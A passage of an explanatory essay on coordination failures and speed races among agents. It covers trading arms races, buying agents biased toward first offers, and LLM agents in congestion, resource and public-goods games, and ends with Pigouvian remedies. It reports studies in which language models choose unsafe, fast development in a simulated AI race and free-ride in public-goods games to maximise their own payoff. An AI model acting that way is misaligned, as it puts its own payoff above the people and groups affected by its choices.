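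Traffic on closed loops can still be improved considerably. Yan, Kreidieh and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, trained automated cars to improve overall traffic in six simulated road systems, some closed and some open. Performance typically improved by 15% to 60% over simulated human driving. Because the comparison was with human driving, these gains do not measure how much worse traffic is when each car learns selfishly.

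Recent work on junctions also finds that cars can do better than an equilibrium. In *CoopDistill*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started from an equilibrium in which connected cars adjusted their acceleration but kept to fixed paths. They then trained the cars to adjust their paths and timing together. Delay fell by 7% to 27% in merges, roundabouts and intersections, though some of this gain came from giving the cars more ways to move rather than from cooperation.

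Giving cars an altruistic goal does not guarantee better traffic either. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (2025) reports that when cars learned to choose routes, selfish cars improved overall efficiency by about 1%, while altruistic ones reduced it by about 7%.

On a busy highway, the most useful restraint may be slowing down before density becomes critical. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a central controller to set maximum speeds on a simulated highway network in Mainz, Germany. Compared with no control, the controller increased the number of cars getting through by 5% and cut average delay by 13%. In a simpler test at a merge, a hand-designed rule that slowed approaching cars also let more of them through, even though it lowered their average speed.

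## Racing to be first

A seller who answers a customer second may sell nothing, whereas a driver who slows down on a busy highway still reaches the exit. When the main effect of speed is to decide who wins, each rival can gain by paying to go faster. But if they all pay, they have spent the money and still finish in nearly the same order.

Suppose two equally fast firms compete for an order worth 10. Each wins half the time, so each earns 5 on average. Either firm can spend 3 on speed, which guarantees that it beats a rival that does not. The table shows the average payoff of the firm whose choice is on the left.

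| | The rival doesn't pay | The rival pays |
|---|---|---|
| **Don't pay** | 5 | 0 |
| **Pay 3 for speed** | 7 | 2 |

Each firm earns 2 more by paying, whatever its rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. When both pay, each still wins half the time, but together they earn 4 instead of 10. The 5 that a fast firm takes from a slow one is a transfer between them, so the group loses only the 3 that each firm spends to win that 5 or to avoid losing it.

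A higher price for speed makes the race more wasteful, until the price reaches 5 and neither firm gains by paying. At a price of 4.90, the two firms would spend a total of 9.80 to compete for 10. The firms may also upgrade more than once. If either can buy another lead for another 3, they face the same choice again, because they can't recover the money they have already spent. After two upgrades at that price, each firm has spent 6 to earn 5.

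With more rivals, spending on speed can use up nearly the whole prize. If five firms compete and none pays for speed, each earns 2 on average. In equilibrium, three pay and the other two give up. The three earn 0.33 each after costs, and a fourth would lose money by joining them.

Speed can be useful in itself. If the two firms' spending gets the product to the customer a month sooner, and the customer values that at more than 6, the race is worthwhile overall, though not for the firms.

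### Trading by the microsecond

The best-measured human example comes from financial markets. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied a futures contract and an exchange-traded fund that both follow the S&P 500 index of American shares. Their prices move together almost perfectly over a minute or more, but not over a millisecond. When the futures price jumps, any offer to sell the fund at the old price is briefly too cheap. The firm that posted the offer rushes to cancel it, while other firms rush to buy.

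The exchange handles these messages one at a time, so one firm comes first even if every firm saw the news at the same instant. If six equally fast firms respond, the one that posted the offer has only a one-in-six chance of cancelling it in time.

*The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) describes what firms paid to trade faster than their rivals. In 2010, a new $300 million cable cut the time a message took between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13, and some firms reportedly paid up to $300,000 a month to use it. A few years later, microwave towers and lasers had made the cable seem obsolete. Budish and colleagues found that the typical trading opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011 but was just as profitable, so firms had to be faster to make the same profit.

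Firms that post offers expect to lose some of these races, so they cover their losses by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices. Every investor who trades with them, including those outside the race, pays a little more.

Exchanges' ordinary records leave out failed orders, so they don't show who lost a race. To identify the losers as well, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, obtained every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about its 350 largest stocks over nine weeks in 2015. For the 100 largest, they counted an average of 537 races per stock per day, or about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after a loser's, but small random delays in the exchange's computers caused the exchange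 to process it first.

Races accounted for about 22% of trading in those 100 stocks. The average race was worth only about £2, but together the races were worth roughly £107,000 a day. Six firms won 82% of the races and accounted for 87% of the losses, so a few firms of similar speed were competing with each other in much of the racing.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending these races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%, measured by the gap between buying and selling prices. They put the total prize at around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Competition should push firms' spending on speed towards that amount, as it did with the five firms, but the estimate doesn't show how close spending has come. Some of this spending is also not lost to society. A fee for placing a server next to the exchange's computers only moves money to the exchange, whereas building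 a cable to save 3 milliseconds uses labour and materials.

Aquilina and colleagues say the move from human traders to electronic markets clearly reduced the cost of trading, so the evidence does not count against fast trading in general. The waste they describe comes from competing over ever smaller fractions of a second. Budish and colleagues proposed collecting orders and processing them together, for example every tenth of a second. A firm 10 microseconds faster than its rivals would then benefit only if news arrived in the last 10 microseconds of an interval, which is one ten-thousandth of the time.

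### Buying agents that take the first offer

A race for speed can also start because buyers don't wait. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated markets in which language-model agents ordered restaurant meals or hired contractors for customers, while other agents represented the businesses. The researchers told each buying agent to find the cheapest business that met all of its customer's requirements.

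The buying agents chose the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues conclude that answering quickly gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, which they describe as an advantage of speed over quality. The smallest gap they report is below that range. When GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5.

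These ratios compare early offers with late ones, so they do not show how much worse a first offer could be before an agent would wait for another. An agent loses nothing by accepting the first of several equally good offers.

Another of their experiments suggests that haste can leave customers worse off. When the search tool returned 100 businesses instead of 3, the value customers got from their purchases, minus the price, fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor offers that arrived early. Confusion from the longer list could also explain part of the drop.

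Even the smallest bias would give sellers a reason to race. Suppose three equally good contractors each make £10 on a job, and customers take the first offer 60% of the time, the second 27% and the third 13%. If the contractors are equally quick, each comes first, second and third equally often and earns an average of £3.33 per customer. A contractor can also pay £1.50 per customer to answer before any rival that hasn't paid. If only one pays, it earns £4.50. If all three pay, each again gets a third of the jobs but earns £1.83. A contractor that then stopped paying would always come third and earn only £1.30, so they all keep paying.

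Bansal and colleagues warn of such an arms race, but they did not observe one. The agents in their markets did not learn from earlier sales, and no business could respond to the bias by becoming faster. Their results show that some models released by 2025 gave sellers a strong incentive to hurry. A test of the race would let sellers pay for speed over many rounds and measure whether they spend less on quality.

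### A development race with a chance of losing everything

A firm hurrying to release a product may save time by skipping safety work. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned this trade-off into a two-player game in which each player represents a company. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, then had language models play it.

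In every round, each player chooses between slow, safe development and fast, unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. A slow round moves a player forward by 1 step and a fast round by 1.5. The players also earn points each round. The table gives the points of the player whose choice is on the left.

| | The other is slow | The other is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Fast** | 2.4 | 2 |

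The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and each later round, it ends with a probability of 20%, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player who is further ahead at the end wins 100 points, and tied players get 50 each. But a player who wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything, including the points from earlier rounds. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the player went fast, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. For example, when the maximum is 60%, a winner who went fast in a third of the rounds has a 20% chance of losing everything. A player who finishes behind faces no risk and keeps the points from each round.

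A player always earns more in the current round by going fast, and two fast players earn more per round than two slow ones, so only the risk could give a player a reason to go slowly. The next table shows a player's average total when each player keeps the same speed in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both slow | Both fast | Fast against slow | Slow against fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
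| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10%, going fast is better whatever the other player does, and when both go fast, each earns slightly more than if both had gone slowly, so fast play is not a failure from the players' point of view. At 60% and 90%, the payoffs in the table form a stag hunt. A player should go slowly at 60% only if the other is at least 68% likely to do the same, but at 90% a 3% chance is enough.

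Players can also mix the two speeds, so they are again tempted to cheat. In a nine-round race against someone who always goes slowly, a single fast round is enough to win the whole prize. If the maximum risk is 90%, that round adds only a 10% chance of a setback, and the player earns about 99 points on average instead of 59. A player who was sure that the other would always go slowly would go fast once, so both players will keep going slowly only if each expects the other to retaliate.

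### What theory predicted and what people did

To predict behaviour, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population in which players copy rules that earn more and occasionally switch rules at random. The four rules were always slow, always fast, and two that copy the other player's last move, one starting slow and the other starting fast. With their main settings, players chose fast 99.2% of the time at the lowest risk, 98.0% at the middle one and 1.9% at the highest.

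The drop to 1.9% depends partly on which rules the simulation includes. None of the four rules has a player hold back at first and then, unprovoked, go fast late in the race, when the other player may have no time to respond.

People responded much less to the risk. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online, and 340 completed the game, which had a 100-point prize worth £2. From the second round on, participants went fast 64% of the time at the lowest risk and 56% at both higher levels. The researchers' planned comparison of the two higher levels found no difference. Their simulation matched the human pattern better when earnings had much less influence on which rules spread.

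Participants' choices depended more on what the other player had just done than on the level of risk. In one version of the analysis, the odds that a participant went fast were about 2.3 times as high after the other player had gone fast. A separate test of participants' willingness to gamble did not predict how they played.

The evidence that falling behind makes people go fast is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the full analysis, being ahead was linked to playing fast less often when both players had gone slowly in the previous round. The link was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in a version that left out how the participant had started. Fernández Domingos and Han made these comparisons after their planned tests found nothing, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

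### How language models played it

Pham and colleagues compared seven language models with the human participants over the first five rounds. Humans went fast 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22%, Claude Opus 5 at 33% and GPT-5.4-nano at 54%.

Responses to risk differ in ways these averages don't show. The table gives the percentage of fast choices over whole races for five of the models. The human figures leave out the first round.

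| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary prediction | 99.2 | 98.0 | 1.9 |
| Humans | 64.0 | 55.8 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0 | 80.1 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0 | 72.3 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8 | 70.8 | 62.6 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7 | 49.6 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3 | 15.1 | 14.5 |

The three Gemini models slowed down as the risk rose, though far less than the simulation predicts at 90%. The two GPT models hardly responded to the risk. GPT-5-nano was cautious even at the lowest risk, where two players do slightly better by both going fast. Claude Opus 5 came closest to switching sharply from fast to slow. It went fast in nearly every low-risk decision and almost never at high risk. It went fast 33% of the time overall, so it probably went slowly in most medium-risk decisions too. At each level of risk, this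 is close to the best outcome for a pair of players in the table of average totals.

GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but the model played differently from people. Pham and colleagues found that the other player's last move was the best predictor of what humans did next, but was little help in predicting what GPT-5.4-nano would do. People also differed from one another more than copies of any one model did.

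Instructions could affect a model's choices more than the game itself did. Pham and colleagues told some models that they represented an executive with a particular attitude to risk. With the payoffs unchanged, the share of fast choices was 50 to 98 percentage points higher under the most daring description than under the most cautious. A low rate of fast play under neutral instructions is therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave for a company that told it to take risks.

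### Knowing the rules without following the game

Human participants had to pass a comprehension test before they could play. To check whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game, Pham and colleagues asked it questions about the rules and about particular moments in a race. The table shows how often it answered correctly.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
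| Look up the points for one round | 100% |
| Work out the final result of a race | 53.3% |
| Work out the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Update the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

The model could repeat that a fast round is worth 1.5 steps, but usually failed to apply such rules to a race in progress. A player with this weakness may go fast because it has miscalculated its risk, or go slowly because it wrongly believes it is ahead. Its choices are therefore weak evidence of how it weighs speed against safety.

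The way the game was presented also affected this model's play. When Pham and colleagues showed it the immediate consequences of each choice, its rate of fast play rose from 52.0% to 60.8%, though the margins of error overlap. In another test, they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and told different stories around the same game. The stories affected the model's choices only when P meant safe.

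Qwen was not one of the seven models compared with humans, and most of those are probably more capable, so the audit does not show that they misunderstood the race. But each model would need its own test because, as the audit shows, correct answers about the rules do not establish that a model can follow the game. Without such tests, the rates of 17% to 83% describe what the models did under particular instructions and are weak evidence about whether they understood the danger and accepted it.

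### Risk to the racers and risk to everyone else

In this game, a setback harms only the player who took the risk. The other player loses the prize if overtaken, but nobody outside the race loses anything. Both papers acknowledge this limit, which affects how we judge fast play. With a maximum risk of 10%, two players who always go fast earn a combined 122.4 points instead of 118, so racing makes sense for them.

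Suppose each setback also harmed the public, as a dangerous product might. Two players who always go fast and tie would cause 0.2 setbacks per race on average. The public harm would outweigh their extra 4.4 points if each setback did more than 22 points of damage, which is less than a quarter of the prize. The players' payoffs would not change, so self-interested players would have no new reason to slow down.

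## When many agents run the same model

Agents can also do badly as a group when no agent gains from it. Suppose ten agents share a server that can run five jobs at once, but crashes and completes none if it receives more. In every round, each agent either submits a job and takes a small penalty, or waits. If all ten run the same fixed policy and see the same information, they all make the same choice, so the server either sits idle or crashes.

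Neither all waiting nor all submitting is a Nash equilibrium. When the others all wait, an agent gains by submitting, and when the others all submit, it saves itself an attempt by waiting. In a tragedy of the commons or a coordination failure, agents are stuck because none can gain by changing alone. Here any agent could gain by changing alone, but identical agents all change together. As in the game of chicken, they need to act differently from one another, but they have no signal for which of them should submit. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* calls such games anti-coordination. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes the failure of identical language-model agents to divide up targets as part of a "symmetry trap".

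Randomness helps a little. If each agent flips a fair coin, five submit on average, but six or more submit in 386 of the 1,024 possible combinations. The server therefore crashes in about 38% of rounds and completes only 2.5 jobs a round on average. If each agent submits with 40% probability, the server crashes in 17% of rounds and averages 2.9 jobs a round, compared with five under a rota.

The probability of submitting is a speed choice because it sets how often an agent tries to use the resource. But agents can have the right average speed and still overload the server. If all ten submit together every other round, they average five jobs a round, but the server alternates between sitting idle and crashing.

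### The El Farol bar and the minority game

*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) contains the best-known version of this problem. Each week, 100 people decide whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, and the evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 turn up. They can't consult one another and know only how many people came in past weeks. A forecast that everyone believes turns out wrong, because all 100 go if they expect a quiet night and nobody goes if they expect a crowd.

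Arthur gave each of 100 simulated people a random handful of simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks". Each person relied on whichever rule had been most accurate. Attendance kept fluctuating but averaged 60. If too many people came for a while, rules that predicted crowds became more accurate, so more people stayed at home.

This correction depends on people having different rules. If everyone had the same rules and the same history, a case Arthur left for readers to consider, they would all trust the same forecast, so attendance would be either 0 or 100 every week.

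Challet and Zhang, in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, reduced the problem to a minority game, in which an odd number of players choose between two sides and those on the less popular side win. With 1,001 players, at most 500 can win, and any split less even than 500 to 501 leaves winning places unfilled. Groups whose players could remember more past rounds split more evenly, so greater ability helped everyone in this case.

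Challet and Zhang then repeatedly replaced the worst player with a copy of the best one. The group wasted less over time when the copies included occasional random changes. With exact copies, the best player's clones eventually filled the population and wasted a great deal. A strategy can succeed because few others use it, and copying it removes that advantage.

Independent choices also have limits. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026) describes a related problem with as many restaurants as customers. A customer is served only if nobody else chooses the same restaurant. When there are many customers, choosing at random feeds about 37% of them. Customers who learn from experience can raise this to 50–80%.

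### Language models and a scarce resource

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), groups of three or four language-model agents played a version of El Farol. An agent scored a point for using the resource when there was room or staying away when there wasn't, and lost a point otherwise. With four agents and two places, groups of larger models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds. Groups of smaller models did so in 53.8%, and agents flipping coins would have done so in 31.25%. The scoring rule encouraged overuse. If the other three agents flip coins, the fourth scores a point half the time by using the resource and only an eighth of the time by staying away. If all four used it with the same probability and none could gain by changing, that probability would be about 65%, and they would overload the resource in about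 57% of rounds. Self-interest could therefore account for much of the overload.

The comparison between larger and smaller models is weak evidence, since the runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities that Mori and Johnson assigned to the agents. With three agents and one place, cautious agents overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds and optimistic ones in 89%. The optimistic agents' choices were barely correlated, but each agent asked for the resource nearly every time, so the overloads came from a shared tendency to go too fast rather than a failure to take turns.

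*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) varied scarcity more systematically. Seven agents competed for between one and six places. They used very small models, such as GPT-2, that could run on a device without an internet connection. Each model read the recent numbers of users as a string of digits and predicted the next digit. Software used this prediction to estimate the chance that there would be room. Some agents tended to follow the prediction and others to do the opposite, and in some versions the agents adjusted this tendency through trial and error.

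Johnson compared four such populations with agents that chose by flipping coins weighted to match the capacity. When the resource had room for fewer than half the agents, the coin-flipping agents overloaded it least, and learning agents with identical models overloaded it most. When there was more room, learning agents with different models caused almost no overload.

Johnson concludes that both model diversity and individual learning increase overload when resources are scarce. The evidence against diversity is less direct than this conclusion implies, because the baseline without learning was coin flips already set to the right odds. Among the populations that learned, the one with identical models did worst under scarcity, which suggests that diversity reduces overload.

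In the most elaborate version, agents also formed groups with others of a similar tendency. When the resource had room for only one agent, they overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds, while the weighted coin flips would do so in about 26%. Under scarcity, forming groups still reduced overload compared with the same kind of agents acting separately, because it kept all seven from making the same choice at once. Agents that followed their model's prediction "won" 84% of the time, but nearly all those wins came from not using the resource, because it was usually overloaded and the scoring counted staying away from an overloaded resource as a win.

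Even when overload was low, the agents sometimes underused the resource, which is the opposite error to a tragedy of the commons. With five or six places, only three or four of these agents tried to use the resource on average, so some places usually stood empty.

### Fifty drivers and one warning

Copies of a much newer model made a worse mistake in a simple road game. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 agents running GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads every day. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the fraction of drivers on that road, so an even split would give everyone a 60-minute trip. That split is both the best outcome and an equilibrium, as it was for the two identical roads that Piliouras and colleagues studied, so self-interest and the group's interest don't conflict.

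Every agent knew its own recent travel times. The researchers varied only the message that all the agents received each day.

| Daily message | Average trip | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Nearly all switched roads every day |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 minutes | Many switched, in smaller swings |
| Which road was emptier yesterday | 64 minutes | Split almost evenly |
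| The same tip, plus a warning that many drivers might follow it | 95 minutes | About 96% stayed on one road |

The agents heeded the warning and avoided the road it named, so the predicted crowd never came. The next day's message named the same road again, even though it had been the emptier one. With 47 drivers on one road and three on the other, a driver on the crowded road could have cut a 95-minute trip to 26 minutes by switching, if no one else switched. The agents rarely switched, even when the researchers extended the runs to 100 days.

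People's responses suggest why. In twelve groups of 20 people, the average trip took about 62 minutes, whether they received yesterday's travel times or the tip with the warning. Some people usually took the recommended road and others usually avoided it, so their habits roughly cancelled out. But 98 of 100 agents, in groups of the same size, followed the tip on fewer than a tenth of the days they received the warning.

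Giving agents different information had a similar effect. In groups of 20 agents, trips averaged 71 minutes when all agents received travel times and 95 minutes when all received the tip and warning. When five received the warning and the rest received travel times, the average fell to 65 minutes. Most agents with travel times chose the emptier road and the warned agents avoided it, so the two groups partly balanced each other.

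People who shared the roads with agents learned to take the road the agents avoided. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the people's trips averaged 44 minutes and the agents' 80. The overall average was 71 minutes, well below the 96 minutes of an all-agent group, but all the delay from the uneven split fell on the agents. If such agents drove for customers, those customers would have the longer trips.

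The instructions may have encouraged second-guessing, because they told every agent to consider how others might react. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also became more likely to avoid the emptier road after the warning, but their trips lengthened by only about 3 and 5 minutes, respectively. Every group used a single model. Mixing models within a group would test more directly whether variety helps.

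### An idle server that everyone could have used

The same three researchers, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), found in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* that agents left capacity unused in a task with two servers. Each agent had one job to complete before a deadline. Server A had failed and then recovered, but an outdated status report still listed it as unavailable. Server B worked throughout but could take only two jobs a round.

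In a controlled test, twelve agents had tried only server B. Under the basic instructions, with or without a reminder of the rules, agents running two models never tried A in 1,152 decisions. When given a more detailed status report and a short explanation that A might recover, 99% of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents tried A, leaving B idle in 11 of 12 groups.

In the next test, nine agents each had one job left and one last round. Server A could take six jobs and server B two, so the group could complete at most eight. Ezaki and colleagues showed all nine agents a record of a job that A had just completed. Nearly every agent running Haiku, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6.1 Sol then chose A. Six jobs succeeded, three failed, and B went unused. Agents running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead sent most jobs to B and completed 4.9 on average.

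Self-interest explains very little of this loss. If each agent independently chose A with the best probability, about 74%, the group would complete 7.40 jobs on average. If each chose A with the probability that makes self-interested agents indifferent between the servers, 81%, the group would complete 7.29. Self-interest accounts for 0.11 of the lost jobs, and the unanimous choice of A accounts for the other 1.29. An agent that switched to B while the other eight chose A would have been certain to finish, instead of having a two-thirds chance.

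To test whether identical information caused the problem, Ezaki and colleagues added a random number to each agent's instructions without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in others each saw a different one. The table gives the average number of jobs completed.

| Model | No number | Same number for everyone | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
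| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

This comparison is the strongest evidence that similarity caused the loss, because only the mix of choices within each group changed. Across all groups, each number appeared equally often in the two arrangements, and Sol chose A almost equally often, 160 times out of 216 with shared numbers and 158 with different ones. But Haiku ignored the numbers and Luna almost did, so giving agents different information helps only if it changes what they do.

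Acting alike also does no harm when the agents have few enough jobs or enough time. With six jobs left instead of nine, or with one more round, the Haiku agents still all chose A and completed every job on time.

### Would more capable agents avoid this?

A more capable agent can work out that its copies will probably reason as it does. But if nothing distinguishes the copies, the best they can do with this insight is choose at random with the right probability. In the example of ten agents and five places, they then complete an average of 2.9 jobs a round instead of five. To do better in a single round, the agents need a difference they can use, such as a number or a role. Over many rounds, their different experiences can provide one.

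Letting models reason, by producing intermediate steps before they answer, has had mixed results. When Ezaki and colleagues turned on reasoning for GPT-5.4 mini in the road game, the average trip after the warning fell from 91.5 minutes to between 70 and 75. But agents running the newer GPT-6 Luna at its default reasoning setting crowded onto one road even without the warning, and their trips averaged 92 minutes. In the server test, Sol and Opus both used medium reasoning and still sent their jobs to the same server. Telling Haiku how many other agents were competing made no difference.

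Greater ability may help in some games. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), models hosted by companies did much better than smaller, locally run ones in chicken and other games where agents must differ, but only slightly better, or worse, in some games where agents must match. Despite its title, Johnson's experiment did not test whether more capable models did better or worse. It used "intelligence" to mean a mixture of diverse models, learning and group formation.

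The way software presents information can matter as much as the model. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents moved around a circle after reading a description of the others' positions. Groups of GPT agents synchronized when the description used numerical summaries and never did when it used histograms. With a stronger link between the agents, Claude did the reverse. Agents running the same model are therefore likely to respond alike to the same message, but sharing a model does not determine whether their actions converge.

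### Free-riding has a different cause

Reasoning models have also done badly in public-goods games, where agents decide how much to contribute to a shared fund. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round to keep or contribute. The experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally. If all seven belong to the same group, an agent gets back only 0.23 of each token it contributes, so it earns more by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. But if everyone contributes everything, each gets 32 tokens instead of 20.

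This is the incentive behind a tragedy of the commons, except that agents contribute too little instead of taking too much. Each round, agents could also choose to join either a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another or a group without that option. The table gives results for some of the models. Free-riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Type | Average contribution | Rate of free-riding |
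|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Traditional | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Traditional | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview (one run) | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |

Agents running o1-mini often justified giving nothing by saying this maximised their own payoff. That is correct for a single round without punishment, but these groups earned about 40 tokens per agent per round, compared with 48 for GPT-4o. A random number would not have helped them, because they would have had a reason to give nothing even if they could tell one another apart.

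The results don't show that more reasoning makes a model more selfish. o3-mini's average contributions rose with reasoning effort, although the high-effort figure comes from a single run. The reasoning models also differed from the traditional ones in other aspects of their training.

Newer work gives more weight to how a company trains its models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that a model's provider explained more of the variation in cooperation than its size, generation or ability to reason. Four leading Anthropic models cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models did so between 1.5% and 6.3%. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), seven of eleven models contributed more to a public good at the end of the game than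 at the start, and only one contributed less. People usually contribute less as such games go on.

Reasoning may mainly make models follow a game's incentives more closely. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested the reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. The partner's strategy influenced their decisions to cooperate more than it influenced those of non-reasoning models. In a game where cooperating is always the player's own best choice too, they cooperated every time, unlike the non-reasoning models.

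Similarity can even help when agents need to choose the same action. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports that similar models cooperated more in a set of games that included a public-goods game. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, two copies of a model tended to choose the same action in stag hunts and public-goods games, which brought their joint payoff closer to the best possible. They also tended to choose the same action in games where they needed to choose different ones to do well.

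## Remedies: prices, rules and learners that respond to one another

Agents on the shared channel go too fast because their payoffs don't include the loss they cause others. The most direct remedy is to charge them for that loss, an idea economists trace to Arthur Pigou.

At the optimum, each of n agents sends at 1/(2n), and each extra unit of rate costs the other agents (n − 1)/(2n) between them. Suppose every agent pays that amount per unit of rate. If the others send t in total, an agent's best rate is then

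(1 − t − (n − 1)/(2n))/2.

For two agents the charge is 1/4. If one of them sends at 1/4, the other's best rate is (1 − 1/4 − 1/4)/2 = 1/4, so both stay at the optimum. The charge also removes the dilemma when the agents can choose only between 1/4 and 1/3. In units of 1/144, an agent pays 9 at the slow speed and 12 at the fast speed. After paying, it keeps more by staying slow, with 9 rather than 8 against a slow partner and 6 rather than 4 against a fast one.

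The agents gain from the charge only if they get the money back. At the optimum each earns 1/8 and pays 1/16, so it keeps 1/16, less than the 1/9 it earned without the charge. If each agent's payment goes to the other agent, both end up with 1/8. If they pool the payments and split them equally, each gets back half of what it paid, so the charge has only half its intended effect.

The right charge rises with the number of agents, to 0.45 for ten and 0.495 for a hundred, but a rough figure still helps. Ten agents that pay only 0.25 fill 68% of the channel and earn 87% of the best possible total before the charge is subtracted, compared with 33% if they pay nothing. Too high a charge does harm. A lone agent harms nobody, but if it has to pay 0.45, it slows from 1/2 to 0.275 and loses a fifth of the best possible total. Whoever sets the charge therefore has to measure speeds, estimate the harm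 and collect the money.

### When a remedy can be temporary

If the channel's operator drops the charge once both agents have settled at 1/4, the slope of each agent's own reward jumps from 0 back to 0.25, and the agents start climbing towards 1/3 again. Fixing a tragedy of the commons requires a lasting change of incentives, because going faster becomes profitable again as soon as the change ends.

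A temporary charge may be enough to fix a coordination failure. If the two drivers on the winding road both go fast, a charge of more than 2 on fast driving makes going slowly better for each driver, whatever the other does. Once both are slow, the charge can end, because a driver gets 4 by staying slow and only 3 by speeding up. If the drivers are learning, the charge has to last until each goes slowly more than two-thirds of the time, and later exploration could still undo its effect.

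A promise could replace the charge, but only if the other driver believes it. A driver who plans to go fast gets 3 if the other slows down and 2 if not, so even that driver would gain by promising to go slowly. A deposit is more convincing. Suppose one driver puts down 2.5 and loses it by going fast. Going slowly is then best for that driver whatever the other does, so the other can safely slow down too, and the first driver gets the deposit back.

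On the channel, such a commitment hurts an agent that makes it alone. If one agent binds itself to 1/4, the other does best at 3/8, and the first earns 0.094 instead of 0.111, so both have to be bound. Meeting repeatedly can make this easier, because the threat of retaliation can turn a tragedy into a coordination problem, but the agents must be patient and able to see who went fast.

### Tolls that drivers can calculate themselves

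*Learning System-Efficient Equilibria in Route Choice Using Tolls* (Ramos, da Silva and colleagues, 2018) combines the corrective charge with Q-learning. Its smallest example is a ten-driver version of Pigou's two roads, one that always takes 10 minutes and one that takes 1 minute per driver on it. Without a toll, all ten take the second road, although an even split would cut the average trip from 10 minutes to 7.5. A driver on the second road adds a minute to the trip of everyone else there, so the toll equals the number of drivers on the road. With five drivers, the road takes 5 minutes plus a toll worth another 5, which matches the other road's 10 minutes, so nobody has a reason to switch. The split saves 25 minutes in total and the tolls are worth 25 minutes, so the drivers are better off only if they get the money back.

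A car can calculate this toll without counting the others. If delay is proportional to some power of traffic, the toll is the exponent times the car's own delay, which is its travel time minus the time the trip would take on an empty road. The car calculates the toll after the trip, so it reflects that day's traffic. Tolls set in advance from the previous day's traffic can be badly wrong. If all ten drivers used the second road yesterday and five use it today, each of the five pays 10 for a harm of 5.

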